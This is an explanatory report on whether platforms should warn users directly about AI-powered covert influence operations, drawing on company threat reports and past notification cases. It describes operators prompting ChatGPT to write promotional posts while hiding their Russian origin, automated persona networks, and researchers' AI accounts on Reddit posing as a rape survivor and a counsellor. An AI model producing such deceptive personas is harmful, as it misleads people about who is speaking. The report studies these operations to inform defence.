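# Should Platforms Warn Users Directly About Active AI Influence Operations?

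## What is an AI influence operation, and who is told about it now?

An influence operation is a coordinated attempt to sway public opinion while hiding who is speaking or why. A government, political party or hired firm sets up accounts under invented names, or a news site with no newsroom, and uses them to promote views that readers would take less seriously if they knew the source. The posts need not be false. Many are ordinary opinions and some link to genuine news stories, but they mislead readers about who is behind them.

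In 2017, Facebook, now Meta, began publishing reports on the influence networks it removed. Other large platforms have done the same, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has published similar reports since 2024. Platforms seldom notify the people who followed the fake profiles or argued with them. Researchers have hardly tested whether platforms should warn these people directly while a campaign is still running, which is a separate question from whether to remove the accounts.

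The companies' definitions of these operations limit what a warning could truthfully tell anyone. In *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), OpenAI defined a covert influence operation as a deceptive attempt to manipulate opinion or political outcomes by actors who conceal their identity or intentions. Meta's policy term is coordinated inauthentic behaviour, which covers networks of accounts, Pages and groups that work together under false identities to mislead people. Meta states in its *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) that it acts on the deception and not on the content, whether the operators are foreign or domestic. One of the personas Meta removed this year was "Ani, 25, Berlin", a probably AI-generated young woman who shared opinions about Armenia. Meta knows that Ani is an invention but has not established that anything she posted was untrue, so an honest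 notice to her followers could say that she was invented but not that her posts were false.

Russia is the most frequent source in Meta's count, with 53 networks since public reporting began, followed by Iran with 41 and China with 14. But not all operators are hostile foreign states. Meta's list this year also includes a network run from Ukraine and Bulgaria that argued for supporting Ukraine's military. Google's *Influence Operations Bulletin Q2 2026* (2026) lists 157 YouTube channels linked to the United States that backed one American party and criticised another.

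When a company finds such a network it carries out a takedown, which means that it removes the accounts, pages and content it links to the operation. Meta's *Security* page describes the aim as removing each network as a whole, because piecemeal removal makes it easier for the operators to carry on. Attribution is the harder part: the judgement about who is behind the network, and how sure the company is. Platforms can see internet addresses, login patterns and shared devices. DiResta, in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, pointed out that such signals might give a platform confidence that a network operated from China without establishing who ran it or whether the government directed it. (Renée DiResta helped run the work on these networks at the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research centre that has since closed under political pressure, so she has a stake in the argument.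 On this point the companies' own wording bears her out. Meta mostly writes of "links to" individuals in a country.)

### What AI adds

An AI influence operation is one that uses generative AI for its personas, text, images, video, replies or planning. The label no longer distinguishes a separate kind of operation, since every coordinated network in Meta's August 2026 report used generative AI in some form the company could identify. Uses ranged from a synthetic profile photo to automated production of text, images and video. Meta described this as a real change from a year earlier.

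The company named three trends. The first is personas that stay consistent across media, so that one invented person has a portrait, a biography, videos in which she speaks to the camera, and research articles under her name. The second is automation. A commercial operation in Israel, probably working for several clients, connected its accounts to an AI company's programming interface and generated comments tailored to each post. In an arrangement the operators called "Mother-Child", a few main accounts posted the message and clusters of fake accounts responded enthusiastically. Meta removed 1,044 Instagram accounts in that case, and about 248,000 accounts followed one or more of them. The third is that generated video now works well enough for routine use. The network behind Ani, which targeted Armenia's parliamentary election in June, made videos whose characters matched their profile photos,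 which would once have taken a lot of manual work.

Companies see planning less than any other use of AI in influence operations. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user later asked it to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without it. The campaign appeared to be part of a large bureaucratic effort that used AI alongside at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts.

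OpenAI reported that some AI-written posts drew tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch drew almost none, and that the popularity of the posting account probably mattered more than the text. Two Six Technologies, a contractor that analysed pro-Russian and pro-Chinese accounts on X from 2024 to 2026, found that the operators were using AI to behave more like people, not just to post more. This finding matters most for warnings because readers used to have some chance of spotting a fake by its clumsy English or borrowed photograph. As AI removes those clues, only the company can see more of the evidence. Meta still finds these networks mainly through technical and behavioural signals, which ordinary users can't access.

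### The International Burke Institute

One operation from the summer of 2026 is unusually well documented, because two companies and several newsrooms worked on it in turn.

The International Burke Institute presented itself as an independent think tank in Tel Aviv. Its web domain dates from February 2025, and it registered as a nonprofit in Israel that July, according to The Insider's *Kremlin-linked Israeli "think tank" turns into a boxer-shorts parody* (2026). Its main product was the Burke Sovereignty Index. According to Šlerka's *International Burke Institute* (2026), the index claims to measure the "true sovereignty" of nearly 200 countries in seven areas. It ranks the United States first, China second, Switzerland third and Russia fourth.

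OpenAI found the institute through social media posts. A cluster of ChatGPT accounts was writing comments for Substack, Telegram, X, Facebook and LinkedIn. The users wrote their prompts in Russian, connected through VPNs because OpenAI does not offer its service in Russia, and told the model to hide any sign that they were Russian. Much of their output promoted the institute, so the investigators checked 36 articles that its website attributed to its experts. They found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. A paper on migration governance, taken from the Migration Policy Institute in Washington, appeared under the name and photograph of Kate Howell, a professor of food science in Australia.

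ChatGPT's role in the operation was small. It wrote the promotional posts, replies asking real Substack users to follow the institute, and some German-language posts for a Telegram channel. OpenAI found that its models had not produced the articles or the country reports. Some of these seem to have gone through cruder translation, since one report called Germany's "traffic-light" coalition the "Svetofor coalition", after the word for a traffic light in Russian and other Slavic languages.

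OpenAI banned the accounts and passed what it knew to Meta. Meta then removed seven Facebook accounts, nine Pages and eight Instagram accounts. About 200 accounts followed at least one of the Pages, and about 200 followed at least one of the Instagram accounts. The operators also spent around $6,400 on advertising, so more people may well have seen the material than followed it, but Meta did not say how many.

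OpenAI published its findings on 25 August, and the French newspaper Le Monde reported on them the same day. Meta's report followed on 27 August. *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), a Fortune story, reported that Susan Ariel Aaronson, a professor of international affairs at George Washington University whom the site listed as an author, had not known it was using her name until the reporter contacted her. She told him that she had no association with the institute and found the affair disturbing. About a week later, Brandt's *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* reported that the site listed at least three current or former experts of the Council on Foreign Relations, the American think tank where Brandt works, and that none of them had ever heard of the site. Radim Polčák, vice rector of Masaryk University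 in Brno, learned of his supposed role from the Czech newsroom investigace.cz, which ran its story six weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. Later in October, the World Bank, the United Nations and other bodies that the site had named as partners told The Insider that they had never worked with it.

The people whose names the operators had stolen perhaps had the strongest claim to a warning, but they heard about the operation from journalists, if at all. OpenAI's report named several of them and does not mention any attempt to contact them. Meta's account of the case gives the removal and the follower count but does not mention any warning to the followers.

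OpenAI could not have written to the followers. It can see the operators, because they are its customers, but it has no record of who read what they published. Meta had such records for perhaps 400 accounts. The larger audience was on Telegram, where the operation's channels generally had between 10,000 and 20,000 followers each, and on Substack, where the operators had replied to real users by name. Only Telegram and Substack could have reached those people. Most AI influence operations are split between companies in this way, so the company that discovers a campaign is often not the one that could warn its audience.

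The case also shows the limits of what a prompt warning could have contained. In August, OpenAI judged that the accounts "very likely" came from Russia, but said it could not determine how they were related to the handful of people representing the institute in Israel. The institute publicly rejected the allegations. Journalists working from leaked documents connected it only in October to the Social Design Agency, a Moscow firm that Meta holds responsible for Doppelganger, Russia's most persistent campaign of this kind, known for its counterfeit news sites. A notice in August could have told followers that the think tank's promoters were hiding a probable Russian origin and that most of a sample of its articles were copies, but it could not have named who was responsible.

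### Who the reports are for

The companies disclose influence operations mainly through published threat reports, which describe the operations they have removed. The reports differ a good deal in what they offer an ordinary reader.

Meta's reports are long and give each network its own entry, with the number of accounts, the countries targeted, the followers and the advertising money. Meta first disclosed networks in individual posts, then moved to monthly reports in 2020 and quarterly ones in 2022. By May 2026 it was publishing only twice a year. The delay between removing a network and reporting it matters most around elections. Ahead of Hungary's election this spring, Meta removed a Russian network that posed as local Hungarian and Ukrainian media and had about 15,200 followers. Meta didn't publish the report describing it until August, months after the vote.

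Meta says it publishes these reports to inform industry, government and civil society, and to hold the operators accountable. It shares technical indicators in a repository for security researchers. In the case of an Iranian network that posed as American students and activists, Meta shared information with US law enforcement and gave the story first to Axios, which published it as *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026). About 79,400 accounts had followed that network on Instagram. The report's chapter on coordinated networks doesn't mention any notice to them, or to the followers of any other network it covers. The omission seems meaningful because the next chapter describes in detail the messages Meta sent to young users who had contact with terrorist accounts.

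OpenAI publishes case studies with screenshots, which it says are for its own industry and "wider society". Google's bulletin is terse. A typical entry gives the number of YouTube channels, the country, the language and whom the material favoured. One entry, for example, covers 13 channels linked to Argentina that supported a candidate in Colombia's presidential election. It doesn't include channel names or audience figures, so someone who had watched one of the channels for months could read the entry without recognising the channel.

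TikTok (2024) set up a dedicated report on covert influence operations after disrupting 15 of them, with 3,001 accounts, in the first four months of that year. According to Social Media Today, each entry gives the number of accounts, their combined followers and a short description of the operation's aim, and TikTok also reports on old networks that have tried to return. By 2025, TikTok was publishing these disclosures monthly (TikTok, 2025). NATO StratCom COE, a NATO-accredited research centre on strategic communications, found the platforms' reporting inconsistent overall and named TikTok as the one that had published detailed information.

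These reports are useful. Brandt, who used to direct the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center, wants AI companies to issue them regularly because they leave a public record, give journalists and academics leads, and let other companies act. The Burke case went much as she describes, with Meta acting on OpenAI's information and reporters finding the rest. But this system informs professionals. A member of the operation's audience learns of it only if she happens to see the news coverage and remembers the name of an account that no longer exists.

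### X and the 200,000 accounts

X, formerly Twitter, made the least detailed recent disclosure. On 27 August its Global Government Affairs account announced that the company's safety team had identified a bot farm of about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts. About 200 of them had posted against AI data centres in the United States. DiResta called it the company's first public takedown in years.

It is a little uncertain whether X took the accounts down. TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* treated them as suspended, but the sentence it quoted from X is a general statement that the company takes such attempts seriously and suspends accounts that violate its authenticity policy. Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026) found it unclear what action X would take, and X did not answer its questions. X gave no figures for reach and did not explain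 what the other 199,800 accounts had been doing.

There is no public sign that X notified the users who had followed, reposted or answered the accounts. X announced no such notice, and Axios, TechRadar and DiResta didn't report one. X could have written to people privately, but if it had notified a large number of users, some would probably have posted screenshots within days.

Outsiders also get less information than they once did. In October 2022 Twitter gave researchers six sets of posts from networks it had traced to China and Iran, and the Stanford Internet Observatory and a partner published an analysis within a week. DiResta counted more than 70 such analyses by her centre between 2019 and 2024. Nothing comparable accompanied the August announcement, so users had nowhere to check whether they had been talking to one of the 200 accounts.

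### A ladder of warnings

Arguments about "warning users" become confused when one side means a press release and the other means a pop-up message. The four main forms of warning differ in who receives them and in what the company needs before it can issue them.

| Form of warning | Who gets it | What the company needs |
|---|---|---|
| Public report | Whoever looks for it | A finished investigation |
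| General warning | Everyone | Nothing about any particular campaign |
| Label on content | Whoever sees the post or account | Content that is still online |
| Direct notice | Users who had contact with the operation | Records of that contact |

A general warning alerts people to manipulation without identifying the affected content. A specific warning identifies a campaign, its accounts or its claims. Threat reports are specific but reach few of the people concerned. When OpenAI exposed a Chinese campaign against data centres in June, it made a more general appeal, asking industry, governments and the public to "remain alert" for similar attempts. This gave readers little idea of what to look for.

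The main advantage of labels is that they put the warning on the content itself, but they fit badly with takedowns. Once a company deletes a network, it has no posts left to label, and people who saw them earlier never see a label. To keep labels visible, the company has to leave a known deception running.

A direct notice avoids that problem because it goes to the person instead of being attached to the post. The company uses its records to find users who followed, replied to or shared an operation's accounts, and sends each of them a message. Meta already does something similar for young people in contact with terrorist networks, so it has the means to send such notices. It is less clear what should count as contact. Following a Page for a year involves much more contact than scrolling past an advertisement, and the threshold determines whether the Burke notice would have gone to 400 accounts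 or to a much larger number that Meta has not disclosed.

In the autumn of 2026, the closest thing to a direct notice came from Rotten Reliable News, an anonymous collective of pranksters that runs a web domain once used by Doppelganger. CRC's *An Unsolicited Website Makeover* (2026), an analysis by a group that studies hostile influence campaigns, followed the collective's work. Between 9 and 23 October the collective replied publicly to users on X, in English, French and German, to tell them that they were talking to Russian bot accounts. It had no access to X's records, so the users had only a stranger's word for it. On 22 October, within hours of the newspaper exposés, somebody broke into the Burke Institute's website and turned it into a catalogue of boxer shorts modelled by the head of the Social Design Agency. The collective soon claimed responsibility. Old links to the sovereignty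 index now led to the parody, which in effect served as a label, but no one has measured whether it changed any visitor's mind.

### Three meanings of "active"

A direct warning is most useful while an operation can still affect people. Companies and journalists use "active" and "ongoing" to describe at least three situations, and in each one a different company can warn users.

Investigators usually need time to map a network before they act, and during that time they know about the operation but its audience does not. OpenAI described the Burke website as it stood on 17 July and published on 25 August, more than five weeks later, without saying when it banned the accounts. A warning before removal would reach people while the posts were still in front of them, but it would also alert the operators before the company had finished investigating.

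An operation may also continue on other services after one has removed it. The Burke site was still publishing after both OpenAI and Meta had acted. In the data-centre case, OpenAI's *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign* (2026) appeared on 1 June, nearly three months before X's announcement. TechSpot noticed that at least two of the images in X's post had already appeared in OpenAI's report. The two companies had probably been looking at the same campaign, or part of it, and the accounts stayed on X all summer after OpenAI had published its findings. The Stanford researchers had earlier found dozens of accounts still live on X after Meta had identified them, 81 of them linked to China. Even when an operation has been detected, a warning depends on someone passing the finding to the company whose users see the operation, and on that company being willing to use it.

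Finally, an operation may return after removal. TikTok's reports have a place to record this, and Google's bulletin lists 1,763 channels from one long-running Chinese network in April and another 5,090 in May. The Burke Institute recovered from its hacking and was publishing again by 2 November. Doppelganger, Russia's most persistent operation, which Meta has tracked since 2022, stopped abruptly on Meta's platforms in late January 2026. It returned more than a month later, in March, aimed at Hungary, and by late May it was again targeting France and Germany, as it usually does. A notice about particular accounts goes out of date quickly when the operators replace them in bulk. Meta also blocks most of Doppelganger's advertisements before anyone sees them, so although the operation is constantly active on its services, there may be almost nobody to warn on a typical day.

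## What happened when platforms notified users directly?

Platforms are publicly known to have notified users about their contact with a covert campaign only a few times. Twitter and Tumblr did so in 2018, after Russian operators had posed as Americans around the 2016 presidential election. That summer, Facebook notified people who had signed up for one protest. In 2025, the moderators of a Reddit forum told members that some of the accounts arguing with them had been AI. Meta now notifies young users who had contact with terrorist accounts, and it is the only company to have reported a measured effect. Nobody has published research measuring whether a notice about an influence operation changed what its recipients believed or whom they trusted. The cases are better evidence on practical matters, such as which users a company can identify and how a notice can hurt people who did nothing wrong.

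### Russia's Internet Research Agency

The Internet Research Agency was a St Petersburg organisation with ties to the Russian government, and its staff posed as Americans on several social networks. Facebook estimated that up to 126 million people may have received the agency's posts. At a Senate hearing in November 2017, Senator Jack Reed asked Facebook's general counsel, Colin Stretch, whether the company felt obliged to notify them. According to Fortune's *Facebook Pressured to Notify People Who Saw Russian Posts* (2017), Stretch was not sure Facebook could identify them, because its estimates came from modelling, not actual counts, but he did not rule out notifying them. Senator Mark Warner compared Facebook to a medical facility, which would have to tell people they had been exposed to a disease. More than 83,000 people signed a petition asking Facebook to tell its users.

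Critics found Stretch's answer hard to believe, since Facebook tracks likes and clicks closely enough to sell advertising based on them. The two sides were partly talking about different people. A company can easily list the accounts that followed a page or liked a post. But the 126 million also included people who may have scrolled past a post without interacting with it, and a model can estimate their number without identifying them.

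Facebook chose to let users check for themselves. On the Friday before Christmas, it announced a tool in its help section. According to CNN reporter Donie O'Sullivan in *Twitter To Tell 677,775 People They Interacted With Kremlin-Linked Trolls*, users could see whether they had followed any Facebook or Instagram account that the agency ran. The tool helped only people who had heard of it and wondered whether they had been exposed. Tristan Harris, a former Google employee turned social media critic, had argued that many people would not believe they had been manipulated unless Facebook told them, and the tool did nothing for them. It probably also missed most of the audience. BBC's *Tumblr deletes 'Russian troll' accounts* gave Facebook's figure of 29 million Americans who received the agency's posts directly, with many more receiving them from friends who shared them. People in that larger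 group who had never followed one of the pages would have checked and found nothing.

Twitter emailed users directly, and announced the emails on 19 January 2018, according to Quartz. Twitter (2018) first counted 677,775 people in the United States who had followed one of the agency's accounts, or had retweeted or liked its tweets during the election period. By 31 January it had notified about 1.4 million people, though the number of Russian accounts it had identified was still 3,814. The total roughly doubled because Twitter had broadened its definition of contact to include people who had quoted, replied to or mentioned the accounts, and had also written to people who had opted out of most of its emails.

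Journalists had trouble with these numbers too. Quartz reported that 677,775 people had seen the tweets, but Twitter had counted only people who had followed the accounts or retweeted or liked their posts. In its update of 31 January, Twitter said its notices would not go to everyone who saw the content. *Twitter Doubles Its Estimates, Saying 1.4 Million Users Interacted With Russian Propaganda* (Reilly, 2018) explained the wider criteria correctly, but its headline suggested a new discovery. If reporters misread a careful count, some recipients probably did too.

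In a copy of the email obtained by CNN, Twitter told the user that they had interacted with one of the agency's accounts but did not say which one. The user could not look it up because Twitter had already suspended the accounts and their tweets were gone. Twitter sent the emails more than fourteen months after the election. Recipients learned that something they had once liked or followed was Russian propaganda, but they could not tell whether it was a joke, a slogan or a claim they still believed.

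Naming the accounts would have helped users. One of them, @TEN_GOP, posed as the Tennessee Republican Party, and Kellyanne Conway, later a White House counsellor, retweeted it days before the election. Another belonged to "Jenna Abrams", an invented conservative woman with more than 70,000 followers. A follower who remembered Abrams could have reconsidered specific things she had posted. The name would also have been useful later, because the persona returned to Twitter twice under the same name, and both times Twitter acted only after CNN reported it.

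Twitter later reassigned 228 of the accounts, about 6 per cent, from Russia to Venezuela, and added a footnote to its announcement. Anyone who had contact only with those accounts had therefore received a mistaken email about Russian propaganda. Since Twitter had not named the accounts, these people could not know that the correction applied to them.

Twitter also promised to send a short survey to a small group of recipients, but it seems never to have published the results. No other company is known to have notified so many people about an influence operation, and the survey answers would have been the most direct evidence anyone has on the question. It is also not publicly known how many people opened the email.

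Tumblr, the blogging platform, did better two months later. In *Tumblr Confirms That Russian Trolls Spread Misinformation On Its Service*, Vanian (2018) reported that the company had found 84 of the agency's accounts the previous autumn. According to Silicon Republic, Tumblr made the discovery while helping an official investigation, which prevented it from disclosing anything until March 2018. By then BuzzFeed News had reported on Russian trolls who posed as Black activists on Tumblr. An official investigation may therefore keep a company from warning users quickly, even if it wants to.

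According to The Register's *Tumblr troll-ban follows February indictments* (2018), Tumblr emailed anyone who had liked, reblogged, replied to or followed one of the agency's accounts, and listed the usernames. A reblog copies a post to the user's own page with any comments attached, so one post can collect a long chain of replies. Tumblr deleted what the agency's accounts had posted but left these chains in place because they contained the words of real users, who had often been arguing with the trolls. Users could decide whether to keep or delete the chains on their own pages. Recipients could therefore search for a listed username and see what they had reblogged and what they had written in reply.

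The Outline's *Tumblr bans accounts associated with Russian election meddlers* reported that Tumblr told recipients "democracy requires transparency". HuffPost found many people on Twitter praising the company, and some sharing the emails they had received. This is weak evidence of how recipients in general reacted, because people who share an email are the ones who found it interesting. Tumblr does not seem to have said how many people it emailed, or to have followed up with any of them.

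### A real protest on a fake page

These notices came long after the fact. In the summer of 2018 Facebook had to tell people about something that had not happened yet.

White supremacists planned to rally in Washington on 12 August, a year after a rally in Charlottesville where a white supremacist drove into a crowd and killed a counter-protester. A Facebook page called "Resisters", which had about 20,000 followers, created an event page for a counter-protest, "No Unite the Right 2 - DC". On 31 July Facebook removed 32 pages and accounts, including Resisters, and deleted the event page. CBS News' *Protest organizers upset that Facebook disabled their event's page* reported that the company planned to inform about 2,600 users who had shown interest in the event and more than 600 who had said they would attend. In a statement quoted by Vice, Facebook said it would begin that day. Facebook has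 come closer than any other company to warning people about an active operation, and it acted twelve days before anyone could turn up to the event.

But the protest was genuine. Mark Lance, one of the organisers, told WGBH that activists had been planning it since June, mostly offline and through people they knew. Five legitimate pages had co-hosted the event. Facebook's evidence of a Russian connection included an Internet Research Agency account that had been an administrator of Resisters for seven minutes. Resisters also had a real activist helping to run it. Brendan Orsinger, who was well known in Washington, had agreed to help after someone from the page approached him. Only later did he come to suspect that one of his contacts, a woman called Mary, might not exist.

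Facebook handled the organisers badly. At about nine on the evening before it deleted the page, an employee emailed them to ask for a time to discuss the event. According to HuffPost, the email gave no hint that Facebook suspected a fake account or meant to delete the page, and several activists took it for spam or phishing. Designers of notices face the same risk, because an unexpected message about suspicious accounts looks a lot like the messages people learn to delete.

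Facebook then announced the takedown on a press call, and several news outlets presented the protesters as pawns of a Russian operation. April Goggans, an organiser with Black Lives Matter DC, feared that people trying to work out what was legitimate would stay away. "Over the past 18 hours, we've been having to prove we exist," she said. The organisers objected mainly to the deletion and the publicity, and the effects of these are hard to separate from the effect of the private notices. Facebook offered to help promote a new event page, which soon had more than 1,500 people attending or interested. That figure is the closest thing to a measure of the outcome, but it doesn't show whether the warnings kept anyone away.

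The EFF (2018), an American digital rights group, argued that the genuine organisers should have had a say in what happened to their page and in how Facebook contacted the people who planned to attend. This seems a modest demand, since the organisers could have told Facebook within an hour which parts of the event were real. A notice reading roughly "one of the hosts was fake, the protest is going ahead, here is the new page" would have served everyone except the operators. The EFF's article also shows how quickly attribution becomes more definite as people repeat it. The group had to correct the article because it had gone further than Facebook, which had found connections to the Russian agency but had not attributed the network to any group or country.

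Facebook also limited whom it would notify. A spokesperson told WIRED, as quoted in Aaron Swartz Day's *Facebook Makes A Huge Mistake*, that it was "premature" to alert all 290,000 people affected by the campaign. Facebook planned to notify about 1 per cent of that number. The choice was defensible, because those people had a decision to make within two weeks, while someone who had only followed Resisters did not. But it meant that the other 99 per cent would depend on news coverage, which was less accurate than a notice could have been.

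### The AI commenters on r/changemyview

On Reddit's r/changemyview, people post an opinion, invite counterarguments, and award a "delta" to a commenter who shifts their view. Between November 2024 and March 2025, University of Zurich researchers secretly ran AI accounts there to test how persuasive AI was. The experiment would have looked like an influence operation to forum members, since the accounts posed as people while trying to change minds, but it wasn't one in the ordinary sense because the researchers were academics with no political client.

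Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, later analysed 1,532 of the comments, from 33 accounts. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* put the full number at 1,783. For some of the comments, one AI model inferred the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their posting history, and other models used this to tailor a reply. The AI claimed an identity in 43 per cent of the analysed comments, and in 65 per cent it appealed to personal experience it could not have had. The personas included a male survivor of statutory rape, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter.

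The researchers told the forum's volunteer moderators on 17 March 2025, after the experiment had ended. The moderators told the members on 26 April, after filing an ethics complaint and waiting for the university to answer it. Members therefore learned that they had been talking with AI about six weeks to almost six months after the conversations took place.

Their announcement was the fullest notice in any of these cases. The CMV Mod Team (2025), in *META*, quoted the researchers' own description of the study, gave examples of the personas, and listed the 13 accounts that were still active. They locked the accounts' comments but left them up for members to read in context, saying that members had "a right to know". They also gave addresses for complaints and invited the researchers to join the discussion, whereas Twitter had done none of these things for its users.

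The moderators posted the notice to a forum with 3.8 million members (Ho, 2025) rather than sending it to users directly, so anyone who didn't visit the forum or read the news could miss it. After the researchers had apologised, Logan MacGregor, one of the moderators, told the podcast Community Signal that it was still an open question whether the team could notify the users who had interacted with the bots. Users who had received replies from a bot posing as a rape survivor had the strongest claim to be told, but they had received no individual message.

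Members reacted with what MacGregor called "collective outrage", leaving about 1,500 comments under the post. He removed a death threat, and the moderators also received some hate mail. Much of the discussion was practical, though. Members asked which accounts Reddit had already closed, how the moderators could be sure that the researchers were genuine, and whether the team should have spoken up earlier. MacGregor listed the closed accounts and said he had enjoyed the level of engagement. Most of the anger was directed at the researchers and their university. In response, the university told 404 Media that the findings would not be published, and Reddit considered legal action. A government running an influence operation would be unlikely to apologise under similar pressure.

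The disclosure's effect on trust is less clear. Sara Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether people would still believe that they weren't talking to bots, and whether the community could do its work if they didn't. Commenters on Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), which reported her question, disagreed. One wrote that if this kind of AI became common, they would stop being persuadable online at all. Another thought that the trust had been misplaced to begin with, in which case members who became more suspicious had become better informed. MacGregor worried that researchers who might help forums deal with AI had now made themselves distrusted.

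Nobody measured any of this. Doing so would require at least comparing members' posts before and after 26 April, and even that would mix the effect of the moderators' disclosure with the effect of the bots themselves. Some members had suspected something without being told. Before he became a moderator, MacGregor spotted one of the accounts as a bot and guessed that a foreign government was behind it. He was right about the bot but wrong about the government. A list of account names later settled the question for him and the other members.

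The case comes closest to the present problem in that AI personas held conversations with particular people and the moderators exposed the personas by name. It is a poor guide to the evidence a company will have, because the moderators had a confession, a list of accounts from the people who made them, and official university documents. A company that discovers a network itself has to infer what those sources established, and will usually be less sure.

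### Meta's messages to young people near terrorist accounts

Meta's Custom Messaging is the only large programme of direct notices that is still running and that Meta has tried to evaluate. When Meta removes a terrorist or criminal network, it finds younger users who had some connection with the deleted accounts and sends them a message on Facebook or Instagram. Meta also alerts people it believes spyware makers have targeted.

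Meta described three of these campaigns in August 2026. In Pakistan it removed about 2,000 accounts, pages and groups belonging to two armed organisations, then wrote to about 130,000 younger users. It deliberately set a low threshold so that even the most loosely connected users would receive the message. In Germany it wrote to about 8,000 people aged 13 to 34 who had followed at least one account it had disabled for terrorism, and it used two versions of the message depending on how involved they had been. In Colombia it wrote to about 20,000 people aged 13 to 25. It began with users who had been friends with removed members of terrorist organisations, then singled out, partly by using AI to examine images, a smaller group whose behaviour also suggested they were vulnerable to recruitment.

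In Pakistan, Meta told recipients how they were connected with dangerous organisations and warned them that they risked further enforcement. It linked to its rules, safety tools and a local civic group's animated film encouraging compassion over resentment. In Germany, it also told recipients why they were getting the message. Meta's reports don't give the delay between contact and message, but in Colombia the removals were in early 2025 and in May, and the messages went out later that year, so the delay was probably months.

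The method came from a pilot in Mexico aimed at people aged 13 to 24 with connections to criminal cartels. According to Meta's *H1 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), the company introduced the messages in phases and measured their effect as it went. Phasing allows a comparison between users who have received a message and those who have not yet received one. More recipients deactivated their accounts, and more removed friends. The unfriending was mainly among male users and those aged 18 or younger. People clicked through most often when the message arrived in their support inbox, where Meta sends notices about a user's own account. This may be a better channel than the email that Washington's organisers took for phishing.

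For Colombia, Meta reported a "robust causal effect on account deactivation" and found that a follow-up message could substantially increase it. It had published the same finding in March in almost the same words, so the two reports should probably count as one result. Meta hasn't published the size of the effect, the size of the comparison group or how long the accounts stayed deactivated. "Causal" implies that it compared people who received the message with similar people who did not, which is much more than anyone did for Twitter's 1.4 million. But a robust effect can still be tiny. With 20,000 recipients, a rise in deactivations from, say, 1 per cent to 1.5 per cent would mean about a hundred more deactivated accounts.

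The reasons for the deactivations are also uncertain. Meta says "disabled" when it closes an account itself, so a deactivation is presumably the user's own act. A young man who deactivates his account after such a message may have decided to break with the people who were recruiting him. He may equally have been scared by the warning about enforcement, opened a new account under another name, or moved to an encrypted service, where the Colombian organisation was already directing its followers. The effect was concentrated among users with the most connections to banned organisations and with earlier penalties for breaking Meta's rules. Meta took this as confirmation that it had chosen the right people, but these users also had the most to fear from further enforcement and the most reason to go somewhere less closely watched. Data on where they went would show which explanation is right, but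 Meta may not have any.

The unfriending in Mexico is more informative, because people who drop particular contacts but stay on the service are responding to what the message was about. If a company tests notices about influence operations, the equivalent responses would be unfollowing related accounts that are still live or deleting posts shared from the fake ones.

There are deeper reasons not to apply the Colombian result to political persuasion. A recruiter for an armed group wants a particular person to join, carry messages or fight. Meta forbids support for such groups, so it can plainly tell a young user to keep away, threaten a penalty, and reasonably count the user's departure as a success. Most people who followed a false political persona have broken no rule and hold a lawful opinion, which they may well have held before they encountered the persona. A company can't decently threaten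 them for having been deceived. If it tried to change their opinion, it would itself be engaging in political persuasion.

People in the two situations also lack different kinds of information. The network in Pakistan included accounts that presented themselves as the official media of a terrorist organisation, so many of their followers must have known whom they were following, and Meta's message mostly told them about consequences. The followers of an influence operation don't know who is speaking, so a notice gives them a fact they had no other way to learn. It might therefore work with less pressure than Meta applied in Colombia. That is a guess, and testing it would require measuring something other than deactivated accounts. Suppose Meta had written to the followers of "Ani, 25, Berlin", and one of them, after reading the message, kept her Instagram account and her views on Armenia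 but stopped counting Ani among the people who agreed with her. The notice would have worked, but a count of deactivated accounts would have missed it.

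## How much harm do these operations do?

A direct notice can prevent no more harm than the operation would otherwise have caused. If the followers of "Ani, 25, Berlin" scrolled past her posts and forgot them, warning them would achieve very little. Researchers have measured part of this harm, mostly for the Russian campaign of 2016 and 2017, and found hardly any change in what people believed. Nobody has measured it for a recent AI influence operation, so the evidence gives only a rough idea of how much a notice could help. Operations also cause harm without changing anyone's beliefs, for example by hiring people under false pretences, and some of that harm is easier to undo.

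### The Breakout Scale

Companies can often see how far an operation spread, but not how it affected the people who read it. OpenAI rates that spread with the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo published in 2020 through the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, before he became an investigator at OpenAI. An operation breaks out when its material starts to spread outside the community where the operators planted it.

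| Category | How far the operation spread | Examples, as rated by OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform | "Tech and Tariffs" |
| 2 | Several platforms without breakout, or several communities on one platform | "Nine-emdash Line" |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms | International Burke Institute (lower end) |
| 4 | Mainstream media report or publish the material | Articles by "Bogus Bylines" |
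| 5 | Politicians, celebrities or other prominent people respond to it or pass it on | "Dark Clark" |
| 6 | It leads to a policy response, violence or other concrete action | – |

Most operations stay near the bottom of the scale. According to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024), none of the first five that OpenAI exposed scored above 2. "Tech and Tariffs", a probably Chinese operation, posted short comments and cartoons on X attacking American technology policy. OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026) puts it in Category 1 because most of its posts drew little or no visible engagement. OpenAI rated an earlier Chinese operation, "Nine-emdash Line", Category 2. It found that the only replies to the operation's posts on X and Instagram often came from the operators' other accounts, so a platform that notified everyone who had replied would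 have been notifying mostly the operators.

High view counts don't prove that an operation is working. Stop News, a Russian operation, ran a YouTube channel that used an AI newsreader and got about 255,000 views across 50 videos. OpenAI found no evidence that anyone had reshared the videos or that the media had cited them.

Press coverage can easily claim more than the evidence supports, as it did with the campaign against American data centres. Axios headlined its August story on the Chinese accounts "China is secretly fueling America's data center rage". But OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) had already found no meaningful breakout beyond the operation's own activity. The operators were exploiting worries about energy prices that Americans already had.

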